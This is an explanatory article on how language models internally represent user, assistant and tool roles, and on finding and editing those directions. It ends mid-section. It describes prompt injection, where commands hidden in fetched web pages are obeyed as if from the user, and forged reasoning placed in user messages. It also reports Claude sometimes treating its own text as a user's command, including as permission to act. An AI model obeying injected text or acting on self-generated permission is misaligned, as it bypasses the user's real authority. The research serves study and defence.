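# Separating user and assistant roles inside a language model by linear edits to its activations

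## What is a role representation, and what would it mean to separate two of them?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chat model is one that its developers have trained further to hold conversations. Developers divide the text of a conversation into *roles*: system for standing instructions, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's replies. Many recent models add a reasoning role for the working they write before answering and a tool role for outside material such as web pages. A role representation is the information in a running model's internal states about which role each piece of text belongs to. Part of this information is linear, meaning it lies along particular directions in the space of internal states, so researchers can measure it with simple arithmetic and change it by adding or subtracting vectors.

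Most work on such edits dates from 2026. Some of it is security research, since a model that treats a stranger's text as its user's may follow the stranger's instructions. Some is meant to make models write convincingly as users, so that researchers can test other models without hiring humans.

### A chat as the model receives it

A chat window shows separate speech bubbles, but the model receives one sequence of *tokens*, the words, word pieces and punctuation marks into which software cuts text, each with its own number. In OpenAI's (2025) simplest example of the format for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The sequence begins with a special token that opens the message, followed by the word "user", a special token that ends the header, the question, and a special token that closes the message. Then the opening token appears again, followed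 by the word "assistant", and the input ends. The model continues with a separately labeled line of reasoning, then the answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", and finally a special token that causes the software to stop the run.

*Role tags* are the special tokens that mark where a role's text begins and ends, and a *chat template* turns a list of messages into a single tagged sequence. Templates can differ even between models descended from the same base model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for language models, compares two such models that use different tags.

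In the gpt-oss vocabulary, the digit 2 is token number 17 whether it appears in the question, the reasoning or the answer. The token doesn't indicate who wrote it, so the model must get any role information it has at that digit from the tokens that came before.

The provider's software inserts the tags, and a user cannot forge one by typing it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, explain that the software sanitises such attempts, for instance by breaking a typed tag into several ordinary tokens. (People who run a model on their own machine can insert whatever tags they like.)

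These few tokens affect, among other things, whether the model answers a piece of text or continues it. Language models continue text by default. In 2020, a model of the GPT-3 generation given "What is 1+1?" might well have produced "What is 2+2?", as if it were writing a quiz. People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, and in 2022 ChatGPT formalized these labels as tags. Chat models can still fall back on continuing text. Hugging Face warns that a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying if the input lacks the assistant tag at the end.

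The tags also indicate how far the model should trust the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the research paper behind their essay, describes user text as external, possibly hostile and in need of a response. It describes assistant text as the model's own output, to trust and continue, and tool text as material to use but never obey. OpenAI ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, placing the user above the assistant and tool output at the bottom. These accounts of the assistant role can both hold, because earlier assistant text is a good record of what the model has said, and the user is still entitled to overrule it.

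A role combines information about where text came from, how much authority it has, and how the model should write. Ye and colleagues call roles overloaded. A direction that distinguishes user states from assistant states could reflect any one of these three things or a mixture of them.

### Why training usually skips the user's words

A model first learns by predicting every next token in a large body of text, and the *loss* is the penalty for predicting badly. When developers later fine-tune the model on conversations, they usually exclude the user's tokens from the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model should learn to produce responses and doesn't need to predict queries. In a conversation with several turns, developers may count every assistant turn or only the last one, but they exclude the user's turns either way. *Safety Mid-Training*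 (2026) follows this convention in its fine-tuning stage by giving every position in the system prompt and user message a label that the loss ignores.

*CoDAE* (2025), which developed a tutoring model, found that without proper masking the model occasionally imitated the student's messages instead of teaching. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes a more general approach, with separate loss weights for prompt tokens and response tokens. The usual practice is the special case where prompt tokens have a weight of zero and response tokens a weight of one. The paper's reason for the change is that a model that gets no learning signal from prompts may handle unfamiliar ones poorly.

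Ye and colleagues conjecture that the user/assistant boundary separates comprehension from generation, though they describe the question as unstudied. They reason that, because of the masking, fine-tuning trains the internal state at a user token only to supply context for later tokens, while the state at an assistant token must also predict the next token. In practice, an edit to the state at a user token can affect the reply only indirectly, through later tokens that draw on that state. An edit at the token where the model is currently writing also directly shifts its choice of next word.

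### The residual stream, and directions in it

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chat models. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token position and adds the result back to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the *residual stream*.

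Components called attention heads move information from the stream at one token to the stream at a later one, which is presumably how role information travels. The digit 2 in the question and the digit 2 in the answer start from the same vector, but their vectors become different as attention heads add information from the tokens before each digit, including the tags.

This design invites linear edits. Since layers communicate by adding vectors, an experimenter can add one too, and later layers will pick it up like any other contribution. The design also explains why people look for directions and don't go hunting for a single "user" entry in the list. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The individual entries have no privileged meaning, so a role direction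 may slant across all of them. (Their detailed analysis covers toy models of at most two layers and sets aside the rescaling that real models apply before each layer reads, but large transformers share the additive structure.)

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a state has only two entries, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. The digit 2 is at (2, 1) when it comes from a user message and at (−0.4, −2.2) when it comes from an assistant message. The role direction is (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one that points from the assistant side toward the user side.

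The *dot product* of a state and the arrow measures how far the state extends along the arrow. It is the product of their first entries plus the product of their second entries, which is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 for the user's digit and −0.24 − 1.76 = −2 for the assistant's digit. The *projection* is the part of the state that lies along the arrow, and it equals the arrow multiplied by the dot product. For the user's digit, the projection is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from the state (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the arrow.

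The assistant's digit leaves the same remainder. In this invented case, the remainder holds everything about the digit that is unrelated to who wrote it. In real states, the remainders would not match, and a role might well occupy several directions at once.

### Role read, role written and persona

Suppose someone has found a user–assistant direction and wants to try it on the arithmetic chat. They could edit the states at the question's tokens to weaken the user signal there. This edit targets the role *read*, which the model assigns to text it is given. If it worked, the model might continue the question as if it were the model's own text. They could instead edit the states after the assistant tag, where the model is composing. This edit targets the role *written*, and if it worked, the model might produce something a user would type, perhaps "What about 9 / 2?", where the answer should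 be.

Ye and colleagues study the role a model reads. They train a *role probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a token's internal state which of the five role tags surrounds it. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, study the role a model writes in, comparing user with assistant. They focus on simulators, which are models that play the user in tests of other systems. Simulators tend to stay cooperative and on task where a real person would get annoyed and leave, and prompting them to play a role doesn't correct this.

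The two teams may not have found the same direction. The probes are trained on identical text inside different tags. Jeong and colleagues instead have a model reflect on one dialogue twice, from the user's side and from the assistant's, and compare the model's states at the start of the two reflections. Both reflections are the model's own responses to a prompt, so they differ in viewpoint and wording but not in role tag. Jeong and colleagues also add the resulting vector at every token of the prompt and response, which could change the role the model assigns to the text it reads as well as the role it writes in.

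A *persona* is different from a role. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the Assistant as a character in dialogues that the language model writes, and they distinguish it from the model as one would distinguish a character from its author. The character can change while the role stays the same. In an example from Hugging Face, the system message asks for a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the model answers the user's question in that style. The reply is still assistant text, inside assistant tags, addressed to a user.

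The word "role" is easy to misread in this area. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extracts "role vectors" for 275 characters, such as bard, ghost and consultant, which the model plays in its own responses. The paper's axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, not whether the model takes a passage to be the user's or its own.

Jeong and colleagues compared their user direction with directions for 20 assistant-like traits, such as helpfulness, and found that most of the trait directions point away from it. The similarities were modest, which fits the view that role and persona are related but distinct.

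### When text reads as the wrong speaker's

The tag around a passage and the style of the passage usually point to the same speaker, but they can conflict. In *prompt injection*, which exploits such conflicts, text from a source without authority gets a model to follow it as an instruction. Typically, an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) fetches a web page in which somebody has hidden a command. The page arrives inside tool tags, which mark it as data, but the model carries out the command as if its user had given it. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model misreading the role, because in their measurements text that sounds like a user's mostly registers as user text even inside tool tags. A model can also resist by recognising a familiar attack, but that defence is brittle because attackers can reword the attack. Their essay cites a May 2026 test in which a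 set of automated attacks still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

Much of the experimental evidence concerns confusion between user and tool text. Confusion between user and assistant text can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in Claude, Anthropic's model, which sometimes writes assistant text that sounds like a user's command and in later turns treats it as a real one. An agent that needs a person's permission before it acts could then mistake its own text for that permission.

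### Erasing a distinction and separating its two sides

Removing the role direction from every token would not fix such confusion, because it erases the distinction between the roles. In the graph-paper example, subtracting the projection from both copies of the digit moves both to (0.8, −0.6). The user's digit and the assistant's digit then have the same state, so no later layer can use that state to distinguish them. Removing the direction can still be a useful experiment, since it may reveal which behaviours depended on it.

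Adding the arrow to every token does not separate the two roles either. Both dot products move toward the user side, from 2 and −2 to 3 and −1, so the gap between them is still 4. This may change what the model does, perhaps a lot, but it doesn't make the two speakers any easier to tell apart.

Stretching the role component to twice its size at every token moves the dot products from 2 and −2 to 4 and −4. This widens the gap without requiring us to know who wrote each token. However, it also amplifies any mistakes the model has made about roles, and those affect the tokens that matter most. For example, if a piece of assistant text reads like a user's command and has a dot product of 1.5, doubling moves it to 3, further onto the user side.

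Separating the roles requires editing each token's activations according to its true role. The edit moves user tokens toward the user side and assistant tokens toward the assistant side, and it moves the misread token from 1.5 to below zero, however much that token sounds like a user. The true role cannot come from the model's own reading, because that reading is what needs correcting. It can come from the software around the model, which inserted the role tags and can identify which tokens arrived as user text, which came back from a tool and which the model has just generated.

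A role tag records the channel through which text arrived, not who wrote it. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a message, the email gets the user tag, and an edit that follows the tags will push it toward the user side. Ye and colleagues note about earlier behavioural studies that a model that follows the wrong text may have misread the text's role, or may have read the role correctly and ignored the ranking of roles. Separating the representations addresses only the first of these problems, so a model could still behave incorrectly after reading every role correctly.

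## How is a role direction found?

Real chats make it hard to isolate a user–assistant direction because, as Ye and colleagues point out, their tags and style go together perfectly. Text inside user tags also reads like a user's, full of questions and requests, and text inside reasoning tags also reads like analysis. A classifier trained on these chats to identify each token's speaker from the model's internal states would probably score very well, but it might score as well by only recognising questions as by finding the effect of the tag.

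The two classifiers would give different results on a web page containing a sentence in a user's style. The one that relied on style would label the sentence as user text even if the model's activations still encoded the tag, and an experimenter would mistake the classifier's error for the model's. A method for finding a role direction therefore has to hold some properties of the text constant while the role changes, and any property it doesn't hold constant can end up in the direction.

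### The same web text in five sets of tags

Ye and colleagues start from text that has no conversational role. For each model, they sample 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma 3, two large collections of text for training language models. They make five copies of each passage and wrap each copy in a different tag (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool), which gives 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens. In the snippet "Beginners BBQ Class!", for example, the token "BBQ" has the same words before it in the user copy and the tool copy, so a systematic difference between its activations in the two copies must come from the tags.

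Real chat templates complicate this because many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant's block, so assistant text normally follows a finished stretch of reasoning. For these models, Ye and colleagues fill the reasoning block with random text of varying length before the assistant copy of the passage, so that distance from the reasoning tag doesn't indicate the role. The filler also moves the passage later in the sequence, and that position would itself indicate the role, so they put matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles. They then discard the states at the filler and tags and keep only those at the passage's own tokens.

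At each layer they train one multinomial logistic probe, a linear classifier with more than two classes. For each role r the probe has a list of weights, w, as long as the state itself, and a single number, b. It scores a state h by taking the dot product of w and h and adding b. The *softmax* formula turns the five scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

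The sum in the denominator runs over all five roles. Userness is this probability for the user role, and Assistantness, CoTness and Toolness are defined the same way for their roles. Training adjusts the weights to give the true role a high probability, with a penalty that discourages large weights. Ye and colleagues choose the penalty's strength by trying values from 0.0001 to 1,000.

It is tempting to take the user role's weights as "the user direction", but on their own they mean very little. If we add the same vector to all five sets of weights, every term in the formula grows or shrinks by the same factor and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Only differences between the weight vectors have a meaning. For user against assistant, the formula gives

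$$\log \frac{P(\text{user} \mid h)}{P(\text{assistant} \mid h)} = (w_{\text{user}} - w_{\text{assistant}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{user}} - b_{\text{assistant}})$$

so the probe's user–assistant direction is the user weights minus the assistant weights. Five vectors have only four independent differences, and the roles therefore span at most four dimensions of a space that has thousands. (The usual penalty, on the squared size of the weights, makes the five vectors sum to zero. The user weights then point from the average of all five roles toward the user, which is still not the same as pointing from assistant to user.)

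Userness also needs careful interpretation, because it can fall even when a token remains just as user-like relative to assistant. Suppose a token scores 2 for user, 1 for assistant and 0 for each of the other three roles. Its Userness is 0.56 and its Assistantness is 0.21. If an edit raises the tool score to 3 and changes nothing else, Userness falls to 0.23 and Assistantness to 0.08. Userness is still about 2.7 times Assistantness, but a plot of Userness alone would show a large drop.

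Only the tags change between copies, so the probe can respond only to the tags' effect on the states of the tokens after them. That effect includes the role, but it could also include a trace of which special token came last, which the model might never use to determine who is speaking. Ye and colleagues therefore accept a probe only if it accurately identifies roles in both neutral web text and real conversations that it was not trained on. They reason that a probe that succeeds on the web text but fails on the conversations has probably learned some regularity of the artificial data. The method also requires the model to separate the roles linearly. Ye and colleagues found this separation for user and assistant in every model they tested, and less often for reasoning.

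### Subtracting one average from another

A *difference of means* needs no training. The experimenter averages the states in each condition and subtracts one average from the other. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses this method alongside logistic regression, notes that with paired data the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. The experimenter could compute such a vector from the web passages above, since each passage contributes the same words to the user average and the assistant average.

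However, the two members of a pair have to differ somewhere, and everything that accompanies that difference stays in the vector. The amount varies a good deal between methods.

A direction separating user text from tool output can be found using role declarations, which are ordinary text stating who is speaking. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into web pages behind 212 different framings, many of which declare a role, and measure Userness only at the command's tokens. To get a direction from similar material, the experimenter prepares two copies of a page, one declaring that the command comes from the user and the other declaring that it is tool output. The experimenter then averages the activations at the command's tokens in each copy and subtracts the tool average from the user average.

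Both copies have the same command, surrounding page and real tag (the tool tag), so the vector captures how a *claim* about the speaker changes the command's activations. It may also reflect the declaration's wording and layout, since the command's tokens can draw on everything before them. With only one command and one pair of declarations, it may also reflect how that command reads after those particular words. Averaging over many commands and declarations would dilute both effects.

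**User against assistant, by viewpoint.** Jeong and colleagues contrasted a model's reflections on the same dialogue from the user's and the assistant's viewpoints. They avoided raw dialogue turns because chat models default to the assistant role. They drew 720 dialogues from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, taking 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming and creative ideation. For each viewpoint, they prompted the model (Qwen 3.5 9B in the main experiments) in three ways. They told it to analyse the dialogue from that perspective, told it to simulate that role, or simply told it that it was that participant. This produced six one-paragraph reflections per dialogue.

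A second model judged how clearly each reflection represented its perspective, and the researchers discarded those that failed. For the rest, they recorded the state at the first token of the reflection, subtracted the assistant's state from the user's within each pair, and averaged the differences.

Both sides of a pair have the same dialogue, task and real role tags. The vector uses the state at the first token of the reflection, which depends only on the prompt and at most one word of the reflection, because a state draws only on tokens up to its own position. In the example that Jeong and colleagues print, both reflections begin with the same word, "Reflecting". The rest of the reflection affects the vector only through the judge's decision on whether the pair counts.

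Apart from the first word, the two sides differ only in whether the prompt contains the word "user" or the word "assistant". The vector presumably holds the model's preparation to write as the user or as the assistant. It may also hold a trace of the word itself, which the three prompt wordings can't remove because they all use the same two words. A fourth wording that used "the person asking" and "the one answering" instead would help. Part of the vector could also represent something like "playing an unfamiliar role", because reflecting as the assistant is close to what the model does anyway and reflecting as the user is not.

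Lu and colleagues, by contrast, average the states over every token of a response. Their vectors describe characters rather than chat roles. For each character, they generate 1,200 responses, discard those that don't express it, and average over the rest. The result captures how the character talks, but it also includes the topics of the responses.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model treats a command as an instruction to carry out or as data to work on. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" follows a request either to execute it or to summarise it as a note. Every prompt is a user message, so the contrast is in how the task uses the command, with no change of role tag. The researchers combine 60 such commands with six families of paraphrases, the two roles, and two formats, with and without quotation marks, for 1,440 prompts per model. They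 record the model's state at the last input token, before it acts. To get the direction, they subtract the average state for data prompts from the average for instruction prompts and scale the result to length one.

The command's wording cancels here, as does its format if both formats occur equally often on each side, but the difference in the model's next task remains. By the last token of the prompt, the model has a sum to calculate in one case and a summary to write in the other, so the vector may well encode the next task as well as the command's status.

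A pair can also differ in style alone. Mogford's *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable* replicates the role-confusion experiments on gpt-oss-20b and compares the model's states for forged reasoning with its states for the same argument in more ordinary language. About 95% of the difference lay outside the probe's role axes. A rewrite changes rhythm, vocabulary, length and perhaps how confident the text sounds, so a direction found from such pairs would mostly capture things the role probe doesn't measure.

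Yu and colleagues also build a set of directions by subtracting activations in failed attacks from those in successful ones. They keep these directions separate from their role direction. This makes sense because successful attacks may differ from failed ones in many ways besides role, and the subtraction would capture any such differences.

### Why a probe and a difference of means disagree

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even from the same states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups. Logistic regression instead fits its weights to all the training states to classify them well.

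When both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, there is an exact formula for the best linear classifier. Write Δμ for the difference between the two averages. Write Σ for the *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each entry of the state varies and how far each pair of entries varies together. The best weights are then

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where ∝ means that the two sides point the same way. Logistic regression comes close to this with plenty of data and a light penalty. If all the entries vary equally and independently, w and Δμ point the same way. In general they don't.

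Take a state with two entries. User text averages one unit higher than assistant text on the first entry and no higher on the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Both entries have a variance of 1 within each group, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The formula then gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

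so w is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from Δμ. The probe gives a large weight to an entry on which user and assistant text do not differ at all, on average.

This makes the probe a better classifier. Suppose the second entry tracks how formal the text is, and formality also raises the first entry. A high first entry could then mean that a user wrote the text or that the text is formal. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry reduces the effect of formality. The gap between the two groups is still 1, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. If the groups are the same size, accuracy rises from about 69% to about 80%.

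A heavy penalty also pulls the weights back toward Δμ, so two probes trained on the same states with different penalties can point in different directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* first rescales every entry to a variance of one, a common step before logistic regression. This wouldn't help in the example, where the variances are already one and the weights differ from Δμ only because the entries are correlated.

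Brain researchers have the same problem when they interpret classifiers trained on scans. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* warns that the weights reflect the decision boundary and the correlations among features, and may not show where the underlying activity is. The study applies a correction from Haufe and colleagues, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along Δμ again. Anyone with a role probe and the states it was trained on could apply the same correction.

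*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in real models using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For compassion, the similarity averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest states overlapped more. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so the invented example isn't extreme. Compassion and honesty are traits, not chat roles, but the wrapped web passages may be a harder case like honesty in Qwen, because a tag's effect on a token could easily be small compared with the variation between tokens.

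### Which one to read with and which to edit with

For reading, the probe's weights are the better choice. They use the correlations to strip out irrelevant variation, and they come with a threshold.

The difference of means is arguably the better direction for editing. In the two-entry example, adding (1, 0) to every assistant state moves that group exactly onto the user group. Adding (1, −0.8) changes the first entry by the right amount but also makes the state represent the text as less formal, which has nothing to do with who is speaking. Because the two entries normally rise and fall together, raising one while lowering the other also creates a state that real text rarely produces. Later layers may respond to such a state in ways that tell us little about roles.

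The probe's score would still rise sharply, because a step along the probe's own weights raises its score more than any other step of the same length. Mogford makes this point about steering experiments. Moving activations along a probe's direction necessarily changes the probe's output, so a higher CoTness or Userness after such an edit is no evidence that the edit worked.

If we subtract the component along w from every state in the example, the group averages are still about 0.62 apart, and a new probe could find the role again. Subtracting the component along Δμ instead makes the averages equal.

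Experiments support this preference, though most of them studied concepts other than roles. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, found that difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic ones and had more causal influence on the model's output. For classification, the paper adds a covariance correction to the difference of means where the covariance is known, and for editing it uses the plain difference. In their work on roles, Yu and colleagues also treat reading and editing separately, fitting logistic probes for reading and using the difference of means for edits. In a reply to Mogford, a co-author of the role-confusion paper described the probe directions as "downstream measurements of the internal role feature, not the upstream causal vector".

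*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* suggests that logistic regression may be preferable to a difference of means where the two groups overlap, because it optimises the direction that best discriminates between them. This argument supports using logistic regression to classify activations, but not necessarily to edit them. The paper also uses the classifier's threshold to select which tokens to edit, which is another classification task. It could therefore be sensible to select the tokens with a logistic regression probe and edit them with a difference of means.

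The difference of means, Δμ, is not necessarily the direction the model uses to distinguish roles. It measures how the average user and assistant activations differ, and later layers might respond to only part of that difference or to something correlated with it. Flaws in the paired texts also affect Δμ. If the user texts are less formal on average, Δμ will contain informality, and steering along it will make the model write informally whether or not its role changes.

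### Checks on a direction

A role direction is credible only to the extent that other explanations for it have been ruled out. Yu and colleagues run four checks on their instruction–data probes in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They score the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

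**Held-out content.** A state has thousands of entries, so a linear classifier can often separate a modest number of training examples by chance. It therefore has to be tested on examples whose content was not in the training set. If one version of "Calculate 24 plus 76" were in the training set and another in the test set, the overlap could raise the classifier's test score. Yu and colleagues keep all versions of the same content in the same set, and in a second test they hold out a whole family of paraphrases. For Ye and colleagues' data, the equivalent is to hold out whole passages, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

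In the paper's counterfactual test, role and format are linked in opposite ways in the training and test sets. For example, if instructions tend to be plain and data quoted in the training set, the reverse is true in the test set, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail.

A second classifier receives only seven surface features of the prompt, and none of the model's internal states: the prompt's length in tokens, the index and relative position of the token being read, the length of the command, the amount of punctuation, the number of wrapper tokens, and the format. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's performance could be explained without supposing that it had found a representation of role.

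The researchers shuffle the role labels at random and repeat the whole procedure. A score well above 0.5 would mean that information was leaking from the training data into the test.

| Test (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen, internal states | Llama, internal states | Surface features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out content | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| Held-out paraphrase family | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
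| Reversed format | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

The probes lose about four points when the format reverses, so they may have relied on it slightly, but most of their performance does not depend on quotation marks. The 0.508 in the last column is a little odd, because format was one of the seven features. A classifier that had learned a perfect link between format and role would rank everything backwards after the reversal and score close to 0. A score near chance suggests that the link in the training data was imperfect, which would make the test less severe than it appears.

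The seven features also leave out the words themselves. A classifier given the words "execute" and "summarize" would presumably do much better than 0.508 on familiar phrasings, and only the test with held-out paraphrases addresses this. All these scores come from the logistic probes, so they show that the distinction is readable at that token but don't directly test the difference-of-means vector that Yu and colleagues use for their edits.

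Yu and colleagues also check whether the role direction might just track "channel", the kind of source a text came from. They build a set of examples with three channels and both roles in each, find the directions that distinguish the channels in Qwen-2.5-7B, and remove them from the states. The AUROC for role falls only from 0.972 to 0.958. The role direction lies at 81 degrees to the channel directions, so the two overlap very little.

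Surface baselines matter just as much when a direction is supposed to predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflict, and predicted which message gpt-oss-20b would follow. Their predictor was the ratio of Systemness to Userness, which are the probe's probabilities for the system and user roles. It reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the states, and 0.52 for shuffled labels.

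The closest equivalent for user and assistant roles comes from Jeong and colleagues, who measured how far simulated users' messages extend along their vector in 3,150 conversations. This measure had a correlation of 0.43 with a judge's rating of how closely the simulator resembled the real user. Real users write short messages, and controlling for length lowered the correlation to 0.31, so message length accounts for part of the original correlation.

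## How well do a model's internal states keep user text and assistant text apart?

In ordinary chats, a model's internal states keep user text and assistant text apart very well. The separation comes mostly from how the text is written and much less from the role tags. It persists when an experimenter removes the tags and mostly persists when the tags are wrong.

### One conversation under three sets of tags

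Ye and colleagues began with a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, and then where to plant them in Austin, Texas. The model reasons before each answer, so the conversation contains user, reasoning and assistant text. They ran the conversation through the model with correct tags, then with no tags, then with everything inside one pair of user tags. Each time, they applied the role probe to the middle layer's state at every token and averaged its outputs over the tokens of each original role.

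| Text, and the reading for its original role | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-style text: Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Reasoning-style text: CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant-style text: Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The first column checks the probe, which was trained only on web text. The probe passes because CoTness is high on the reasoning but only 3% on the user text and 5% on the assistant text.

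A probe for the effect of role tags gives almost the same readings when the text has no tags. A fixed bias toward one role can't explain this, because the probe identifies user text as user and assistant text as assistant.

In the last column, every token is labelled as user text. The probe still scores the assistant's answers as 92% assistant and 1% user, and the reasoning as 2% user. This is the most direct probe result on separating user from assistant text, but it comes from one conversation about tomatoes in one model.

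Removing the tags also leaves the turns in the same order. A list of tips on sunlight and fertilizer still follows a question about tomatoes, and a model could work out from that alone who is answering whom. Ye and colleagues attribute these readings to style, which here has to mean everything in the text, including its content and what came before it.

### Real conversations inside tool tags

The larger test uses user and assistant text inside tool tags, the mismatch that arises when a web page contains a command. Ye and colleagues sampled 200 conversations from two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. They kept only the human messages and had each of four models write its own replies, so that the assistant text matched the style of the model being tested.

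| Model | User text in user tags: Userness | User text in tool tags: Userness / Toolness | Assistant text in assistant tags: Assistantness | Assistant text in tool tags: Assistantness / Toolness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% / 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% / 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% / 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% / 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% / 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% / 2.2% |
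| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% / 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% / 7.2% |

Inside tool tags, Userness stays between 76% and 88% and Assistantness between 85% and 98%. Both would fall to about zero if the tags determined the reading.

The table also shows that tool tags cause little confusion between user and assistant text. For user text in tool tags, Userness and Toolness add up to at least 95%, so Assistantness is at most 5%. For assistant text in tool tags, Userness is at most 2.5%. The experiments wrap conversations in user tags or tool tags but never in assistant tags, so they don't measure how much an assistant tag can raise the Assistantness of user text.

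The percentages in the two tables aren't directly comparable. With gpt-oss-20b, correctly tagged user text scores 99.7% user in the larger test and 74% user in the gardening conversation. This may be partly because the tests used different numbers of roles. Ye and colleagues put chance in the larger test at about 33%, which implies three roles, while the gardening probe could also assign probability to system and reasoning.

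### How much the tag still contributes

The effect of tags is easier to see in odds than in percentages, because a state read as almost certainly one role can move a long way toward another before the percentage drops much. Ye and colleagues call tags nearly invisible in the readings for assistant text, but in Qwen the odds of assistant over tool for that text fall from about 185 to 1 in assistant tags to about 13 to 1 in tool tags. For user text, the odds of user over tool fall from about 20 to 1 to about 4 to 1 in Qwen, and from at least 1,900 to 1 to about 9 to 1 in gpt-oss-20b.

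In a linear probe, each cue's contribution to the logarithm of these odds adds to the others, so the contributions can be roughly estimated separately. For user text in Qwen, the log-odds of user over tool are about 3.0 in user tags and 1.4 in tool tags. If the two tags shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the text contributes 2.2 and the tag adds or subtracts 0.8. In gpt-oss-20b, the tag contributes at least 2.7 and the text about 5 or more. Style has a larger effect than the tag in both models, but the tag's effect is not negligible.

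These are averages over tokens, so the estimate is crude. A Toolness of 18% could mean that every token scores slightly toward tool, or that the tag has no effect on most tokens but fully determines the score of a minority that carry little meaning, such as commas and articles. The two cases would need quite different edits.

The layer profiles are consistent with tag and style making contributions that add. In all four models, the readings for text in tool tags track those for text in correct tags across layers, and the readings for untagged text often lie between the two. This would happen if a correct tag moved the state slightly toward the role and a wrong tag moved it slightly away. The tag's influence doesn't overtake that of style in later layers, but the strength of the style effect does vary by layer. Mogford's replication on gpt-oss-20b found a style figure of about 87% at layer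 8 but only about 67% at layer 12, the layer used in the original paper.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares user, system and assistant messages in 25 models, looking for a "self-index", an internal signal that distinguishes the model's own message from messages by others. Twelve of the models lack one. In those twelve, the difference between a model's predictions on its own message and on the other roles' messages is a median of only 0.46 times the difference between its predictions on user and system messages.

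This is compatible with the strong linear separation of user and assistant text that Ye and colleagues found in every model they tested. A classifier can separate two groups perfectly even when the gap between them is small, as long as the gap is consistent. The size of the gap matters more for editing, and it evidently varies a good deal between models.

Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index even though their templates add no extra formatting around assistant messages, so where the index exists, it isn't just a trace of such formatting. Matching the positions of the messages doesn't remove it either.

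### Which features of the text matter

Some of the best evidence on style comes from forged reasoning, which is text in a user message that imitates a model's reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues measured an average CoTness of 79% for the forgeries and 68% for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that the forgeries exaggerate the markers of the style. When another model reworded the forgeries in ordinary language but kept the argument, CoTness fell to 29% and Userness rose to 63%. The text had a user tag in both versions, but the readings matched the tag only after the reasoning style was removed.

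They also changed one kind of feature at a time:

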